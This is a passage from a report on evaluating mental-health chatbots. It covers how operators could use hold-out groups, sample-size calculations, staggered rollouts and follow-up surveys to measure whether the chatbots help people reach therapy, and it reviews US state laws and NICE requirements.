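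Operators can find the severe cases their software misses only by checking users it did not flag. Suppose the software flags 1,500 of 100,000 users, and interviews confirm severe illness in 900 of them. The operator also invites a random 2,000 of the remaining 98,500 to an interview, and 4 are severely ill. At that rate, the software missed about 197 cases, or 18% of all severe cases. Because this estimate rests on only four cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 36%. Some of those invited will also refuse, perhaps including the most ill. The operator needs clinicians ready to help anyone found to be in danger during an interview.

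### Hold-out groups and sample size

A hold-out group shows what would have happened without a feature. The operator assigns people at random on day 0 and compares everyone in the two groups, including the 110 users in the example who had the feature but never saw a referral. Leaving them out would bias the comparison, because they may have missed the referral for a reason that also affects care, such as quitting the chatbot early.

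A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group that attend care. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that a feature with no effect would appear to have one in only 5% of studies. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that a real difference of this size would be statistically significant in 80% of studies. With p₁ = 0.07 and p₂ = 0.08:

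- n = 7.84 × (0.0651 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 10,900

Confirming a one-point difference in attendance takes about 11,000 people in need per group. With 1,000 per group, the 95% confidence interval in the example runs from attendance 3.3 points lower with the feature to 1.3 points higher.

If only half of the people answer the follow-up survey, the operator has to enrol 22,000 per group. If 5% of all users are in need, it takes 440,000 users to find that many. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of users, such as speakers of one language, all of these numbers are ten times as large. Confirming a large effect takes far fewer people, about 900 per group for a rise from 15% to 20% like the one in the Mexican trial.

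A small therapy app will never have enough users to confirm a one-point difference on its own, but several apps could test the same feature and pool their results. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression* suggests that companies could collaborate to collect data comparing their products.

Bory (2025) writes in *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* that frequent model updates make it hard for research on effectiveness to keep pace. An operator could keep a small hold-out group at all times, change its members each quarter, and record which version of the model each person used. It would then have a comparison ready whenever attendance changed.

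### Testing the chatbot itself

Withholding a referral feature from some users shows whether the feature works, but not whether the chatbot keeps people from therapy, because both groups can still talk to the chatbot. The makers of a new app can give access to a random half of the people who want it, as in the Mexican trial, but nobody can randomly take ChatGPT away from people who have used it for years.

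The company could instead send a random half of its users an invitation to talk through their problems with the chatbot. Suppose that the invitation raises the share who do so from 30% to 40%, and that attendance at therapy rises from 8.0% to 8.2%. The rise of 0.2 points in the whole group comes from the 10% who responded to the invitation, so for them the effect is:

- (8.2% − 8.0%) ÷ (40% − 30%) = 2 percentage points

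This assumes that the invitation affects therapy only by getting people to use the chatbot, and that it doesn't make anyone less likely to use it. The test also needs about 290,000 people per group. And the company would be encouraging people to rely on support whose effect on treatment is unknown, so an ethics committee might reasonably prefer a test that invites people to use the chatbot less.

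### Staggered rollouts

In a staggered rollout, which researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, areas receive a feature in random order until all of them have it. The operator might switch it on in 20 of 200 areas in the first quarter, then in another 20 each quarter. During the rollout, researchers can compare areas that have the feature with areas still waiting for it. This accounts for winter, news stories and model updates, which affect all areas at once.

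Operators can measure how the feature affects waits in the receiving service by rolling it out area by area. A hold-out group of individual users would not show this effect, because users with and without the feature wait in the same queue. When a whole area gets the feature, researchers can see whether its queue grows compared with queues elsewhere. They can also see whether more people are treated in total, or whether chatbot users just take other people's places.

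The drawback is that areas differ, so the number of areas matters as well as the number of people. Suppose attendance averages 7.5% but varies between areas with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. In a simple comparison where half the areas have the feature, confirming a one-point difference with 100 areas per group would require about 240 users in need from each area. That is 24,000 people per group, more than twice as many as when the operator randomises individuals. With fewer than 55 areas per group, no number of users would be enough. A staggered rollout can often use a smaller sample because researchers also compare each area with its own past.

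The random order is essential because services that volunteer for a new tool may differ from the rest, as in the Limbic Access study. NICE also warns that outcomes vary widely between NHS services, so a badly chosen comparison service could make a useless tool look effective.

When a law changes access on a fixed date, researchers can compare outcomes before and after without an operator running an experiment. From July 1, 2027, a new California law will by default limit children to one hour of continuous conversation with a companion chatbot and two hours a day. Researchers could compare how often 17- and 18-year-olds see a therapist before and after that date, in California and in states without such limits. If the chatbots had been displacing therapy, therapy visits should rise among 17-year-olds in California but not in the other groups. But the law also changes much else about how chatbots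 interact with children, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of the time limits.

### Finding out who attended

The simplest way to learn whether people attended care is to ask them. The Mexican trial combined three surveys with weekly questions about mood, and Angelucci and colleagues recommend text messages as a quick and cheap way to collect such outcomes. An operator could text users after 30, 90 and 180 days to ask whether they had had a mental health appointment and with what kind of professional. Some people may count the chatbot as therapy if they aren't asked about the professional.

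Getting people to answer surveys is harder. About 82% of the Mexican women answered the last survey, after signing a pledge and receiving $15 for taking part. Only 5.3% of the former Ash users invited by email answered the company's survey.

The comparison can be biased even when both groups have similar response rates. Suppose that 8% of each group attended care, and that 40% of those who didn't attend answer the text. Among those who attended, 60% answer in the hold-out group and 70% answer in the group with the feature, because they feel grateful to the chatbot that encouraged them. The operator would find attendance of 11.5% in the hold-out group and 13.2% with the feature, though there was no real difference. The overall response rates would be 41.6% and 42.4%, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. One remedy is to phone a random sample of people who didn't answer and see whether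 they differ from those who did.

Health records avoid this problem, but the operator should not see them. It could ask users for consent before assigning them to groups, then send a university their names, dates of birth and groups, without their conversations. The university would match these to appointment records and report only totals, so the operator would not learn who saw a therapist.

Records miss therapy that people pay for themselves, and users who agree to linkage may trust doctors more than those who refuse. Linkage is relatively easy to try in England because NHS Talking Therapies already has a national dataset. American records are scattered across insurers and clinics, so asking users by text message may be the only practical method for most operators there. Using both methods for some users would show how accurate their answers are.

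### Is it ethical to withhold a feature?

Operators need hold-out groups because they don't know whether their features work. In the invented example, the hold-out group did slightly better. Withholding a feature that might get a depressed person into treatment can seem wrong, but giving an untested feature to everyone is also an experiment on users, and it leaves the operator with no comparison group to learn from.

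This argument doesn't apply to emergencies. Operators should show crisis lines to everyone who seems to be in danger, and several American states require it. Operators can still compare two ways of offering that help, such as a list of phone numbers and a button that starts the call.

An operator can withhold a feature from fewer people by making the groups unequal. To detect the one-point difference, it could keep about 6,000 people in need in the hold-out group and give the feature to about 115,000, instead of placing 11,000 in each group. Someone independent of the company should check the results during the study and stop it if one group is clearly doing worse. Bory suggests that states could require independent ethics reviews, pilot tests or randomised trials for chatbots in mental health care.

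Consent is a harder problem. Technology companies routinely test features without asking users about each test. This matters little when the test changes the colour of a button, but people who confide suicidal thoughts have more reason to object. An operator could ask all users once whether they would take part in such studies, and enrol only those who agree. The results would then apply mainly to such people, but the comparison between the two groups would still be fair.

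Measurement creates privacy risks even without an experiment. A list of users whom software has flagged as depressed could harm them if it reached an employer or insurer, and some people might stop confiding in a chatbot that keeps one. The operator can reduce the risk by storing only the date and severity of each flag, separately from the conversation, and deleting both when the study ends. Children need more protection. From July 2027, California will let operators use a child's personal information only to provide the service, protect safety and security, and comply with the law. Research isn't one of these purposes, so an operator might have to show that following up children is necessary for their safety.

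### What American states require

The first of California's two laws on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

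Starting July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and include the number of times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports.

A million referrals could mean that a million people each saw one message, or that 50,000 people each saw 20. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users expressed suicidal thoughts, so nobody can calculate what share of them received a referral. Operators also don't have to report whether anyone called the crisis line. Someone with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and no suicidal thoughts won't appear in the count, although she might benefit from months of therapy.

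The law limits the report to the listed items, so operators would have to publish these figures elsewhere. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits with a public summary. The final law contains neither requirement. It still requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts using evidence-based methods, so they should have some of the missing figures.

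Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026, which take effect on January 1, 2027. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to post a public report by December 31 each year with the number of referrals they made in the previous calendar year. It also requires a further response, based on clinical best practice, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that the law doesn't define this response. Operators could therefore test which kind of response gets people to talk to someone, though the law doesn't require them to.

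Washington's law requires operators to look for signs of self-harm, including eating disorders. Operators must also publish the previous year's number of crisis referrals on their websites and apps, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. Totals from the three states may not be comparable, because the laws differ in which chatbots they cover and which risks must be detected. Oregon's law, for example, covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship, which could exclude general-purpose chatbots.

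Adam's Law, California's second law on the subject, sets time limits for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, leaves the requirement for an annual count of crisis referrals unchanged. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging them from sharing health concerns with a professional. When a child seems about to attempt suicide, the operator must notify a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line.

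These rules address some ways a chatbot might displace care, but the law doesn't require operators to find out whether it does. Independent auditors must describe the tests operators used to check their safety measures. An operator could meet that requirement using only simulated conversations, without following up with any real children. The first audits aren't due until 2029, companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, and the public will see only a high-level summary.

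More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. A legislature interested in access to care could ask the largest operators to report how many users attended care within 90 days, both among those with the feature and in a hold-out group without it.

### What NICE, device regulators and companies measure

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for digital front door technologies* (2025) sets the most demanding standard for any of these tools. NICE asks the makers of Limbic Access and Wysa's referral assistant to collect data on attendance at assessment and treatment, time to treatment, the length of waiting lists, symptom scores, and patients' age, sex, ethnicity and first language. These data cover several of the seven measures. NICE prefers randomised trials for comparing the effects of treatments. It suggests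 either a stepped-wedge trial or a study that follows two similar groups over time as a practical design for these tools. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the companies don't collect the evidence.

Under the plan, tracking starts when people are referred. That is sensible for a referral tool, but it leaves out people who talked to a chatbot for months and never asked for a referral, and people who gave up halfway through the form. A chatbot could therefore displace a good deal of therapy without affecting NICE's figures, except perhaps by shortening the waiting list.

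Studies of these tools are also slow to appear. One trial compared Limbic Access with a version that lacked the AI and recorded waiting times, dropout and treatment outcomes. The trial ended in December 2024, but NICE had found no public results by July 2025. Since both groups used a version of Limbic Access, the trial can show what the AI adds but not how many people would have sought treatment without the tool.

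Medical device regulators cover fewer products. In 2025 the MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, published guidance on which digital mental health tools count as devices. Whether a tool counts depends largely on its maker's stated purpose, so a chatbot offered for general use can remain outside the rules even if millions of people use it as a therapist. For products the rules do cover, the evidence usually concerns symptoms and safety, and a therapy app could pass on both while its users cancelled appointments with therapists.

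Some American states restrict AI therapy instead of asking for evidence. Bory reports that Nevada prohibits AI systems from delivering therapy and that Illinois bars them from making therapeutic decisions. Neither restriction shows what people do when they can't use AI for therapy, but researchers could check whether therapy use changed after the laws took effect.

OpenAI's published figures cover how often conversations show signs of suicidal planning and how often its model replies as the company wants, but not whether the person called a crisis line the next day or saw a doctor within three months. OpenAI has enough users to study these outcomes. The Australian Psychological Society calculates that about 1.2 million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show signs of suicidal planning. Two groups of 11,000 would be less than 2% of them, and the company could show crisis lines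 to everyone in both groups while testing which kind of follow-up gets more people into care.
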